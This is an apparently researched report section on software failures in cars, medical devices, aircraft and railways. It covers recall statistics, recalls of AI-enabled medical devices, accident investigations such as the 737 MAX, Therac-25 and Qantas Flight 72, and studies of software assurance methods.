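Recalls are the fullest public record of failures in medical devices and cars. In a recall, the maker corrects or removes products already in use because they are defective or break the rules. This record looks much worse than aviation's. In the United States, recalls covered more than 29 million vehicles in 2025, and about a quarter of that year's vehicle recalls involved software. Device makers there start roughly 800 recalls a year, and software causes about one in ten. But companies and regulators decide when to recall a product, so the number of recalls can rise even if the software has not got worse.

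### Why the number of recalls goes up

Suppose two firms sell infusion pumps with the same programming error, which stops the motor once in a million hours of use, and each pump runs 2,000 hours a year. The first firm has 1,000 pumps in use, hears of two failures a year and may blame them on flat batteries. The second has 50,000 pumps, hears of a hundred failures a year and issues a recall. The second firm has the worse recall record, although its software is identical and it is the one fixing the error.

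Regulators also affect the number of recalls. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) separates recalls that the agency influenced from those that manufacturers began on their own. The agency influenced 40 vehicle recalls in 2024 and 102 in 2025, while the total fell from 950 to 891, so the total alone does not show that the regulator became more active.

Recalls also vary enormously in size. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that American recalls covered 147 million medical units in the first quarter of 2026. One recall of convenience kits over a sterility problem accounted for 86 million of them.

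Recall lists also leave out how long people used the products, whereas Boeing's flight hours make it possible to put an upper limit on the rate of crashes caused by software. A recall may concern a fault that has hurt a hundred people or one that an engineer found before it hurt anyone.

### Software's share of device recalls

Software's share of recalls is easier to interpret than the number of software recalls, because a stricter regulator or a larger market should raise software and other recalls alike. The earliest figures below come from the FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) and a paper published by the National Academies. The figures for 2006 to 2011 come from the review *Evidence-based clinical engineering*, and the latest come from a count by the claims firm Sedgwick, which 24x7 reported.

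| Period | Share of device recalls due to software | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1983–1997 | 6% | National Academies |
| 1992–1998 | 7.7% | 242 of 3,140 recalls, FDA |
| 1999–2005 | 11.3% | National Academies |
| 2006–2011 | About 15% | 64% of the 1,210 computer-related recalls, out of 5,294 in all |
| First quarter of 2026 | 11% | 24 of 219 recalls, Sedgwick |

The definitions differ, and the last row covers only three months. Still, software's share of recalls seems to have changed little in twenty years, while far more devices have come to depend on software. Chen and colleagues found a similar share, 9%, among 43,100 recalls of devices cleared through the 510(k) route, in which a maker compares its device with one already on sale. That figure may be too low, because the records list the cause as "other" for another 16% and as still under investigation for 9%, and makers supply most of the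 explanations.

Since June 1997 the FDA has required makers to validate device software. Software's share of recalls was higher in 1999–2005 than in 1992–1998, so the rule did not end software failures. But recalls of devices containing software also rose from 118 to 273 over the later period, probably because more devices contained software. Judging whether the rule made each device safer would require knowing how many such devices were in use.

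The FDA's old analysis also found that 192 of the 242 software recalls (79%) were due to defects that makers introduced when they changed the software after its release. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* covers changes of all kinds and reports that each additional approved modification per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. Part of this association may arise because makers have more reason to modify a device that is already giving trouble.

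In Chen's data, only 283 of the 3,715 software recalls carry a label that mentions a change, while 3,103 carry the label "software design". These counts may not contradict the 79%, because the labels describe the kind of error, not when somebody made it. A maker could easily file a faulty update under design.

The FDA puts a recall in Class I, its most serious category, when the device has a reasonable chance of causing death or serious harm. An FDA official, Anne Reid, told a conference that Class I recalls rose by 232% between 2020 and 2025, according to Craven (2026), in *MedCon*. But makers started between 736 and 865 recalls of all classes in each year from 2020 to 2024, according to government audit figures in Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026). The total therefore grew by at most 18% over those years, so a larger market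 or more diligent reporting explains little of the rise in Class I recalls. Either faults have become more dangerous or the FDA now puts more of them in the top class. Reid said the reasons varied.

Her figure covers every kind of device and gives little information about software. In the study of modifications, software design accounted for only two of 43 Class I recalls.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

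The FDA publishes a list of devices that use machine learning, most of which help doctors read medical images. Several research groups have matched that list to the recall database.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), many more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. About 8% of the devices had a recall within five years of clearance. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found a 13% chance of recall within nine years for 510(k) devices in general. Makers therefore don't recall AI-enabled devices unusually often, but they do recall them unusually early. Lee and colleagues found that 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion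 for 510(k) devices as a whole.

Chen and colleagues attributed 46% of 162 recalls of these devices to software, five times the share for other 510(k) devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covered 691 devices, and makers had recalled 40 of them. It attributed 75% of the 113 recalls to software. The estimates differ partly because Chen's team used the recorded causes, and 23% of the recalls it studied were still under investigation. A high share is to be expected, since many of these devices consist only of software.

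An AI-enabled device can be recalled for reasons other than a failure of its AI. Lin's list includes recalls for a locking mechanism that stopped a scanner from working and for grease that left marks on images of patients' heads. Other recalls concerned ordinary programming errors, such as software that might bring up a different patient's scan for comparison. One device accounted for 27 of the 113 recalls.

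Recalls probably also depend on whether problems are detected. Makers had recalled 14 of the 36 devices with reported adverse events (39%), but only 26 of the other 655 (4%). Worse devices will have more adverse events and more recalls, but makers are also more likely to recall a device when somebody has reported a problem.

Lee's team found that devices with no reported clinical validation (testing on patients or patient data before sale) had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for the year of clearance, the medical specialty and the type of company. The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies, which made 53% of the devices and accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors push these companies to launch early. But large publicly traded companies probably also have more units in use and more staff to handle complaints,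 and the study did not adjust for either. It also counted each recall number once for every device covered, so a single fault in shared software could appear many times.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices from authorisation until a recall or the end of August 2024. Makers recalled 43 of them:

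| Clinical study before sale | Devices | Recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

Untested devices had three times the recall rate of tested ones, but most of that gap disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences. For a typical device, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. Whether the device included hardware mattered more. Makers recalled 12% of products that combined software with hardware, but only 2% of software-only products.

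The paper concludes that missing information about clinical studies was associated with a higher risk of recall. It estimates a 39% increase, but the 95% interval runs from a 16% decrease to a 252% increase, so the data are also compatible with no effect. However, the statistical method is designed to shrink weak effects towards zero, and 43 recalls are few for a model with more than 30 factors, so the analysis could have missed a real benefit from testing.

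### Whether stricter review went with fewer recalls

The share of recalled devices that came through the 510(k) route means little without knowing how many devices took each route. Critics of the route often point out that most recalled devices came through it, and MedTech Dive reports that it accounted for about 71% of the heart devices in Class I recalls between 2013 and 2022. Dubin and colleagues studied all 28,556 devices that reached the American market from 2008 to 2017 and found that the 510(k) route accounted for 97% of the recalled devices and 99% of all devices.

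Makers recalled 27% of the devices that had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review, and 11% of those cleared through comparison with a device already on the market. At any given time on the market, an approved device was 2.7 times as likely as a cleared one to have a first recall, and 7.3 times as likely to have a Class I recall, the most serious kind.

Devices with premarket approval are mainly the riskiest ones, and the FDA orders more follow-up studies of them, which find more faults, so their higher recall rate doesn't show that strict review makes devices worse. Record-keeping also widens the gap. When a maker modifies an approved device, the FDA keeps the new version under the original number, whereas a significantly changed 510(k) device needs a new clearance and counts as a separate product. One approved device may therefore accumulate the recalls of dozens of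 versions.

*Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) found that 68 of 193 high-risk devices the FDA approved from 2014 to 2023, or 35.2%, had a serious recall by July 2025. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that 71.7% of the recalls had causes that were present before approval, such as a poor design, and 10.6% had causes that arose afterwards. The FDA had examined clinical trial data for these devices but missed the causes that were already present. The trials typically followed patients for six to nine months, and half of the recalls came more than 2.6 years after approval.

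Few features of the devices or their trials predicted a recall, but the design of the main trial did. A third of the devices whose main trial had no control group later had a Class I recall, compared with 6% of those whose trial had a control group treated at the same time. Only 20 devices had Class I recalls, so this result rests on small numbers. Serious recalls were also more common among devices for which the FDA had required a study after approval (40% against 23%), perhaps because the agency orders such studies when it already has doubts.

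These studies show that review before sale misses many faults, but they don't test the software rules. They all concern clinical evidence, which rarely exposes uncommon software faults, and none compared makers that closely followed the software standard IEC 62304 with makers that did not.

### Software recalls of cars

NHTSA's annual report does not include the number of recalls that involved software, so several trade publications and consultants have made their own counts. The figures below come from Dealership Guy (2024), a news outlet for car dealers; Digital Dealer, which reported a count by the firm Recall Masters; and AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls*, a consultant's analysis of NHTSA's database.

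| Year | Software recalls | Share of recalls | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 34 | 12% | Dealership Guy |
| 2021 | 61 | 16% | Dealership Guy |
| 2023 | 82 | 23% | Dealership Guy |
| 2024 | At least 167 | At least 18% of NHTSA's total | AutoSoftToday |
| 2025 | 119 | 27% | Digital Dealer |
| 2025 | 232 | 26% of NHTSA's total | AutoSoftToday |

The two counts of software recalls for 2025 differ by a factor of two. So do the counts for 2023, for which WardsAuto's *Finding a Better Way to Fix Software-Related Recalls* found only 41. Software's share of recalls varies less between counts, and by these counts it roughly doubled between 2014 and 2025, to about a quarter. AutoSoftToday's *Q1 2026 Recall Roundup* lists another 39 software recalls covering seven million vehicles.

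Counts of software recalls include some recalls for faults that were not in the software. One of the largest in 2025 covered 694,271 Ford vehicles whose fuel injectors could crack, leak and cause a fire. It counts as a software recall because Ford first tried to deal with the cracks by changing the vehicles' software. Ford added a replacement part only in the fifth recall, more than two and a half years after the first.

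The most common genuine software problem in 2025 was a rear-view camera that showed no picture, which led to 45 recalls. A blank screen is dangerous, but it is also easy to notice and violates a specific federal standard, so it is more likely to lead to a recall than a subtle brake fault. Strict enforcement may explain part of the increase.

Carmakers increasingly repair vehicles by sending new software over a wireless connection. NHTSA's totals show how many vehicles were in recalls that makers fixed wholly or partly in this way:

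| Year | Vehicles recalled | In recalls with a remote fix | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.9 million | 2.0 million | 7% |
| 2022 | 31.0 million | 5.2 million | 17% |
| 2023 | 34.8 million | 2.7 million | 8% |
| 2024 | 29.4 million | 6.8 million | 23% |
| 2025 | 29.3 million | 4.4 million | 15% |

One or two companies can account for most of the vehicles fixed remotely in a year. Tesla accounted for three-quarters of them in 2024, and Ford for more than half in 2025. Of AutoSoftToday's 232 software recalls in 2025, 42 (18%) offered a remote fix.

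Remote repair can reach owners who would never visit a dealer. NHTSA's completion figures for 2024 recalls average 73%, so about a quarter of the vehicles were still unrepaired more than a year later. But cheap repairs may also tempt firms to release software before testing it properly. AutoSoftToday found that 31 of the 232 software recalls in 2025 replaced an earlier fix that had failed. Volvo had repaired over 90% of 413,151 cars with faulty cameras when it had to start again with different software. A remote update to the anti-lock brakes of Ford's Mustang Mach-E caused some cars to lose power-assisted braking. The FDA had found the same pattern in medical devices 25 years earlier.

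### Driver-assistance and driverless systems

NHTSA counts recalls of driverless systems separately. From 2022 to 2025, only Cruise, Pony.ai, Waymo and Zoox had any, and there were at most five a year.

Waymo filed a recall of 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 because its cars had run into chains, gates and similar barriers. In December it recalled more than 3,000, its whole fleet at the time, because they sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles in May after one misjudged another car's movement in Las Vegas and collided with it. It recalled 332 in December because they could cross the centre line near junctions. In each case, the company changed the software and didn't need to replace any parts.

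In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks that drivers were paying attention. It was the largest recall of a driver-assistance system. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the new software had solved the problem.

These recalls happened because the cars met situations their makers had not prepared them for well enough, not because a component broke. ISO 26262, the main car safety standard, does not cover this kind of hazard. The numbers are also easy to misread. Every car in a driverless fleet runs much the same program, so one error can lead to a recall of the whole fleet. And since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving these systems, so it is more likely to learn of their mistakes than of an ordinary driver's.

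### What the recalls do to the counterexample

Regulation does not by itself guarantee reliable software. Cars and medical devices have had safety regulators for half a century, and their makers keep recalling them for software faults. People who cite regulated software as proof that software can be made reliable usually mean aircraft and railway signalling.

Cars and medical devices have weaker records than aircraft and railway signalling, and they face lighter checks before sale. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and most device makers need only show that their product matches an earlier one. Someone other than the programmers must examine the evidence for aircraft and signalling software before it enters service. This pattern fits the claim that strict regulation produces reliable software.

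However, the aviation figures count crashes while the car figures count corrections, so they are not directly comparable. Aviation regulators also order corrections, through airworthiness directives. In November 2025, Airbus told airlines to change the flight-control software or hardware on about 6,000 A320-family aircraft after one pitched down without a pilot command. A fair comparison would set these corrections beside car recalls, or deaths caused by aircraft software beside deaths caused by car software.

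The industries also differ in ways unrelated to their rules. The FDA cleared about 2,800 devices a year in the decade Dubin studied, while airlines fly a few dozen types of aircraft, many of them for decades. Trained pilots can often recover from a software failure, but a driver may have only a second to react. Carmakers have to keep their products cheap enough for households. Any of these differences could produce more recalls under identical rules. Among these industries, researchers have directly compared stricter and lighter review only for medical devices. They found no clear advantage for stricter review, though the riskier devices are the ones that receive it.

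Recalls also can't show whether regulation has improved the software in cars and medical devices. Makers of office programs correct serious errors every month, but usually no law requires them to announce a recall. Because nobody keeps a record of these corrections, office software looks more reliable by this measure.

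## What accident investigations found

Recall databases usually give a one-line cause for each failure, while accident investigators spend months or years on a single failure and publish how the system worked, where it went wrong and who approved it. Rushby relied on such reports to conclude that essentially all flight software failures come from faulty requirements. Six cases from the four industries, three of them involving airliners, can be used to test that claim.

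### The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, bringing the total deaths to 346. On both flights, a sensor falsely indicated a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. In response, a program called MCAS repeatedly moved the tailplane to push the nose down while the pilots tried to climb.

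MCAS worked as Boeing had specified. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) lists this reliance on a single sensor among the nine contributing factors that Indonesia's investigators identified.

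A design that relied on one sensor could be approved because of its hazard rating. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "Major", two classes below "Catastrophic". The FAA allows a Major failure up to once per 100,000 flight hours, and its rule that no single fault may cause a failure applies only to Catastrophic failures.

The rating depended on Boeing's assumption, which followed FAA guidance, that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds (AirlineRatings, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). The Lion Air crew took longer, and the investigators judged the assumption incorrect and inconsistent with a rating of Major.

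Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the tailplane without a command, but it did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause the movement. A false angle reading also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and sets off speed and altitude alerts. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) criticises this omission. The rules were partly at fault. AINonline's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reports that FAA guidance allowed such assumptions without clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once.

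Delegated approval also failed. Boeing employees did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf, as is usual for American aircraft. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and had found the result catastrophic. Several employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency. Rushby had defended delegation by arguing that insiders know a system better than visiting inspectors. The insiders at Boeing did know more, but delegation also depends on insiders telling the FAA what they know.

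Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The new software compares both sensors, activates only once for each high-angle event and cannot move the tailplane further than the pilots can counter with the control column. The NTSB recommended that safety assessments consider how pilots respond to all the alerts that a failure would set off. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS and required the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf.

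### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its nose dropped sharply, and dropped again less than three minutes later. People not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau counted at least 119 injured among the 315 on board, 12 of them seriously.

One of the aircraft's three air data units had begun sending brief false values, or spikes. The flight-control computers were supposed to ignore a value that disagreed with the other two units, and they nearly always did. When a computer detected a spike, it used the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then returned to live data. If another spike arrived at that moment, the computer treated it as a real angle of attack and commanded the nose down.

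The program carried out this algorithm correctly, so the fault lay in the algorithm's design. Airbus's safety assessment had not identified the pattern of spikes that defeated the filter. The hardware was also at fault, though the investigators never found what triggered the spikes. They considered cosmic radiation, among other possibilities, but lacked the evidence to confirm it.

The Australian investigators knew of no other case in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. The limit for a hazardous failure, the class below catastrophic, is one per ten million flight hours. The design may therefore have met that limit, although one event is too few to establish the rate. Airbus changed the algorithm and gave crews a procedure for switching off a faulty air data unit.

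### JetBlue Flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when the nose of the Airbus A320 dropped without a command from the pilots. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA, the autopilot corrected the drop after four or five seconds. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports, an independent site that republishes American investigation records. The crew diverted to Tampa.

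JetBlue's technicians traced the movement to an elevator aileron computer, or ELAC, which converts commands from the pilots or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. BEA thinks the movement probably happened as control switched from one ELAC to another. Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt data the flight controls need. A single high-energy particle can change a 0 to a 1 in a chip's memory.

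Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that airliners don't use radiation-hardened chips because they are bigger, heavier and slower and need more power. Aircraft makers rely mainly on several computers checking one another, and also on software that can repair corrupted data. When Daniels worked on the Airbus A380's landing gear, his team stored three copies of every critical value so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the others.

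EASA (2026) states that a software update introduced the susceptibility. The A320's hardware had not changed. Airbus found the problem in one type of the computer, ELAC B, running software version L104. The previous version, L103+, did not have it. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reports that the update was designed to protect against loss of control in flight, so Airbus appears to have created one hazard while reducing another.

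EASA and the FAA had already published guidance on radiation, and a companion document to DO-178C lists ways for software to protect itself. Daniels is therefore surprised that the update led to an upset so soon after its release. He suspects that L104 added a function that the other computers did not cross-check, and that the software lacked protections such as triple copies, but he calls this a guess. It is unclear who was responsible for the software. Thales, which makes the computer, told Reuters that it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question, according to a post in the System Safety mailing list thread *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025).

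EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives on 28 November 2025. Airlines had to replace or modify the affected computers before the aircraft could carry passengers again, and most went back to the previous version. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 still needed the work by the following Monday. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of the 2,007 American aircraft it covers needed a change, with three hours of labour for each aircraft.

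EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency directive on 22 July 2026. It keeps the ban on the affected computers, defines them more clearly and lets airlines install unaffected versions besides L103+. EASA says that in the worst case the elevator could move far enough to exceed the strength of the aircraft's structure. In August 2026 the NTSB still listed its investigation as ongoing and called the software design a "possible contributing factor", based on a preliminary assessment by Airbus.

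### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and at least three of them died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), largely from correspondence between the maker, the hospitals and the regulators.

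The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-rays required a beam about 100 times as strong, fired at a metal target that had to be in place to protect the patient. In Tyler, Texas, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it to electrons within eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The program applied the correction to only some of its settings and fired the strong beam with no target in the way.

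An accident in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. The program used a one-byte variable to record whether it still had to check the position of the equipment in the beam, and zero meant no check was needed. Instead of setting the variable to a fixed nonzero value, the program added one to it on every pass, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. An operator who pressed the button at that moment got a beam without the check.

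These were programming errors, but earlier machines had contained the same kind of code without hurting anyone in this way. The maker reused software from the Therac-6 and Therac-20, which also had separate circuits to stop a dangerous beam. For the Therac-25, the maker left out those hardware interlocks and relied on the software. After the accidents, a physicist found the Tyler error in the Therac-20 too, where it only blew fuses.

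The FDA had cleared the machine through the 510(k) route without examining the software. The maker's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the number. After the first overdose at Tyler, in March 1986, the maker told the hospital that it knew of no similar accidents, although it had investigated one in Ontario the year before. A second patient at Tyler received a fatal overdose three weeks later. The hospital's physicist and the operator then worked out how to reproduce the fault themselves.

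The maker eventually added independent hardware interlocks. A 1990 law requires American hospitals to report deaths that a device may have caused, and the FDA later required makers to validate software. Leveson and Turner warned against blaming each accident on one bug, because fixing the Tyler error did not prevent the overdose in Yakima.

### Toyota's electronic throttles

Toyota drivers reported that their cars sped up when they weren't pressing the accelerator. In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled millions of vehicles because floor mats could trap the pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Some people suspected the electronic throttle instead, and Congress asked for an investigation. At NHTSA's request, NASA engineers examined the hardware and about 280,000 lines of software.

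NASA reported in February 2011 that it had found no electronic flaw that could open the throttle far enough to cause dangerous acceleration at high speed. It added that the lack of proof did not rule out such a failure. NHTSA concluded that many of the drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal.

In October 2013, an Oklahoma court heard a different account in a case about a 2005 Camry that had crashed in 2007, killing the passenger and injuring the driver. Michael Barr, a software engineer hired by the plaintiffs, had studied the source code for much longer than NASA. He testified that a single corrupted bit could stop the task that controlled the throttle and that the car's safeguards would not reliably detect the failure. Tests in which engineers deliberately stopped the task in a car supported this. According to Barr, NASA had also believed that the main processor's memory corrected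 its own errors, which was not true of the 2005 Camry.

The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, and the company settled before the jury could set punitive damages. Barr identified a way the software could have caused the crash, but nobody found a record of it happening in that car. He was a paid witness, and other engineers can't check his work because the code remains confidential. But if he was right about the memory, NASA had ruled out some failures on a false premise.

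NHTSA had not reviewed the software before the cars went on sale. ISO 26262 did not yet exist when Toyota designed this Camry. Toyota later added software to its new cars that cuts engine power when the driver presses the accelerator and brake together, which should limit the danger of unintended acceleration, whatever its cause.

### The Cambrian line

Trains on the Cambrian line in Wales receive their speed limits by radio through the European Train Control System. On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains ran without the required temporary speed restrictions. One approached a level crossing at 80 km/h, where the limit was 30 km/h to give people at the crossing enough warning. Nobody was hurt, and the problem was discovered when a driver reported that a restriction was missing from his display.

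The signalling computer had restarted automatically the night before and had not reloaded the restrictions. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch reported in 2019 that part of the software that handled them had stopped working, while the signallers' screen still showed the restrictions as loaded. European standards called for an independent check of the upload. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had intended the screen to provide that check, but the same failure stopped the upload and made the screen wrong.

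The investigators also found that the requirements for the software were not detailed enough, the hazard analysis did not cover this kind of failure, and the tests did not show that the screen would display correct information. The supplier had put the software into service without a safety case for the product, a document that the railway regime depends on, and the people responsible for checking had accepted the system without it. Network Rail, which owns the line, introduced checks after each restart, and the investigators recommended a mandatory assurance procedure for its future software projects.

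### Whether the requirements were wrong

One workable test of Rushby's pattern is whether the program did what its makers had specified. Without such a test, the claim is hard to refute, because almost any fault can be described as a missing requirement. The radiation problem on the A320, for example, would count as a missing requirement if nobody had written that the new function must survive a corrupted value.

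| Case | Did the program do what its makers specified? | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Yes | Reliance on one sensor, wrong assumptions about pilots, oversight |
| Qantas Flight 72 | Yes | The design of the data filter, and an unexplained hardware fault |
| JetBlue Flight 1230 | Not yet known | A software update that left data open to corruption by radiation |
| Therac-25 | No | Programming errors, with no hardware interlocks |
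| Toyota | Disputed | Possibly a fault in the code, or no software fault at all |
| Cambrian line | No, since part of it stopped running | Software, incomplete requirements and missing assurance |

The two 737 MAX crashes and Qantas Flight 72 fit the pattern Rushby described. The Therac-25 clearly does not, and the Toyota case would not either if Barr was right. The Cambrian case is mixed because the requirements did not cause the program failure, but better ones would have caught it. Rushby wrote only about flight software, and no aircraft case here contradicts him so far, though the JetBlue investigation still could.

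Britain's Health and Safety Executive found a similar but weaker pattern outside aviation. Its *Out of Control* examined 34 incidents involving industrial control systems, covering the whole systems and not just their software. It attributed 44% of the incidents mainly to poor specification, 21% to changes after the system entered service, and 15% to design and implementation. The rest arose during installation, operation or maintenance.

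Aircraft may show the pattern more strongly because DO-178C takes the system requirements as given. If its checks on the code work, most errors that remain in service should be in the requirements. The Therac-25 had one main programmer and no independent check of the code, and its errors were in the code. This is consistent with the claim that assurance removes programming errors, but a 1980s radiation machine and a modern airliner differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove it.

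### What a case report cannot show

An investigation works back from a failure to its causes. It does not examine similar systems that did not fail, so it has no comparison group. Suppose regulators delegate approval for 90 of 100 aircraft programs and check the other ten themselves. If one program in ten fails under either arrangement, nine of the ten failures will involve delegated approval. A reader of the accident reports might blame delegation, even though the failure rate was the same without it.

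The House committee had good evidence that delegation failed at Boeing, because it could identify information that did not reach the FAA. But it did not compare Boeing with a manufacturer under direct government supervision, and the FAA had also delegated work on earlier airliners with much better safety records. The Therac-25 accidents cannot show how often reused software is dangerous, because investigators had no reason to study machines in which it worked.

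The sample of failures is also biased. Rushby notes that aircraft companies don't publish their internal data, so outsiders learn about a fault only when it leads to an incident. Reviewers may have caught many programming errors before flight, or pilots may have dealt with some without anyone recognising the cause. Errors that hurt nobody are likely to be missing from any count based on accident reports.

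Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT) states in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the Lion Air crash that it investigates only to improve safety and that its reports may mislead if used for any other purpose. Investigators trying to prevent the next accident have good reason to list every factor worth fixing, including minor ones. Adding up these lists across accidents therefore shows what investigators thought worth changing, not how much each factor raised the risk.

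The 737 MAX alone shows that certification does not guarantee that a system is safe. The FAA certified it under one of the strictest regimes in any industry, and two of the planes later crashed.

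## Experiments and measurements on assurance methods

Measuring how often an assurance method prevents failures requires comparing software made with the method to software made without it. Researchers have made a few such comparisons, mostly of single techniques on small programs.

### Faults in Level A and Level B code

*Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (Andy German, 2003) reports what analysts found when they ran static analysis on finished aircraft software. German led a group at the British defence company QinetiQ that advised the Ministry of Defence on certifying military aircraft. His figures combine results from many systems, including flight controls, engine controls and anti-skid brakes, which ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines of code. Daniels, however, describes the work as a study of the C-130J transport aircraft.

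German counted anomalies, such as a variable that the program reads before giving it a value, or code that does not do what its specification says. The rates varied greatly with the programming language:

| Language | Anomalies per 1,000 lines, worst program | Average | Best, with automatically generated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | Not given |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 |
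| SPARK | Not given | 4 | Not given |

SPARK is a restricted form of Ada with tools that check the code as programmers write it. Those tools check for many of the same errors that German's analysts looked for, so part of SPARK's advantage is that programmers had already removed the anomalies. Teams that choose SPARK may also be more careful than others, and the languages weren't all used for the same kinds of system.

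About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. At the average rate, an Ada program of 100,000 lines would contain about 2,500 anomalies, of which about 25 could affect safety.

German found no significant difference between the anomaly rates of Level A and Level B code. DO-178B demands more work for Level A, including MC/DC, so if that work removed many faults, Level A code should have had fewer left. The analysts also found "surprising amounts of dead code" at both levels, although the standard requires tests to reach every statement and all code to trace to a requirement. Some of it may have been code that runs but whose results are never used, which coverage wouldn't reveal.

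German concluded that developers should use static analysis as well as testing, because even extensive testing leaves these anomalies in place. Static analysis can't detect a wrong requirement, though. His comparison of Level A and Level B programs can't show that the extra work at Level A is useless. Suppose a Level B program has 1,000 anomalies, ten of them relevant to safety, and Level A testing would remove five of those ten. The total would drop only to 995, a difference no one would notice. German also doesn't say how many programs of each level he compared.

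### The experiment Daniels proposed

Daniels wanted a direct test of what each level adds. Ideally, researchers would use the service history of software built to the aircraft standard DO-178B, but he thought companies were unlikely to release such data, if it existed at all. He therefore suggested verifying open-source software, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to the same standard. One team would verify it to Level D. A second team would verify it to Level C, then do the extra work for Level B and then for Level A. The researchers would record the defects found and the effort spent at each stage.

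This design would show whether moving from Level B to Level A finds more defects, which German's data can't. It would be weaker on the difference between Levels D and C, because different teams would do the work and one might be better. Open-source programs also rarely come with the detailed requirements that DO-178B needs, so the teams would have to work these out largely from the code and might copy its mistakes into them. Starting from an old release would help, because researchers could count how many of the bugs discovered since then each level would have caught.

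Nobody seems to have published such a trial. *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* (Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues, 2016) reports on a three-year, FAA-funded search for cheaper ways to assure aircraft software. The researchers polled people in the industry, most of whom thought their company's standard was effective, but the poll measured opinions rather than defects. They also found no better alternative to DO-178B in other industries.

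### Whether MC/DC finds more faults

The best-known field trial of MC/DC used the attitude-control software of HETE-2, a scientific satellite. Arnaud Dupuy and Nancy Leveson reported in 2000 that tests added to satisfy MC/DC found important errors that the requirements-based tests had missed. This result supports the criterion, but it comes from one program, and extra tests not designed for MC/DC might also have found some of the errors.

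Heimdahl and colleagues reviewed experiments with automatic test generation tools and concluded that tests generated just to satisfy a coverage criterion, including MC/DC, are not effective, even when they achieve full coverage. But MC/DC appeared to work as a check on tests that people wrote from the requirements or a computer picked at random. Tests with the same coverage score can therefore differ in effectiveness depending on how they were made.

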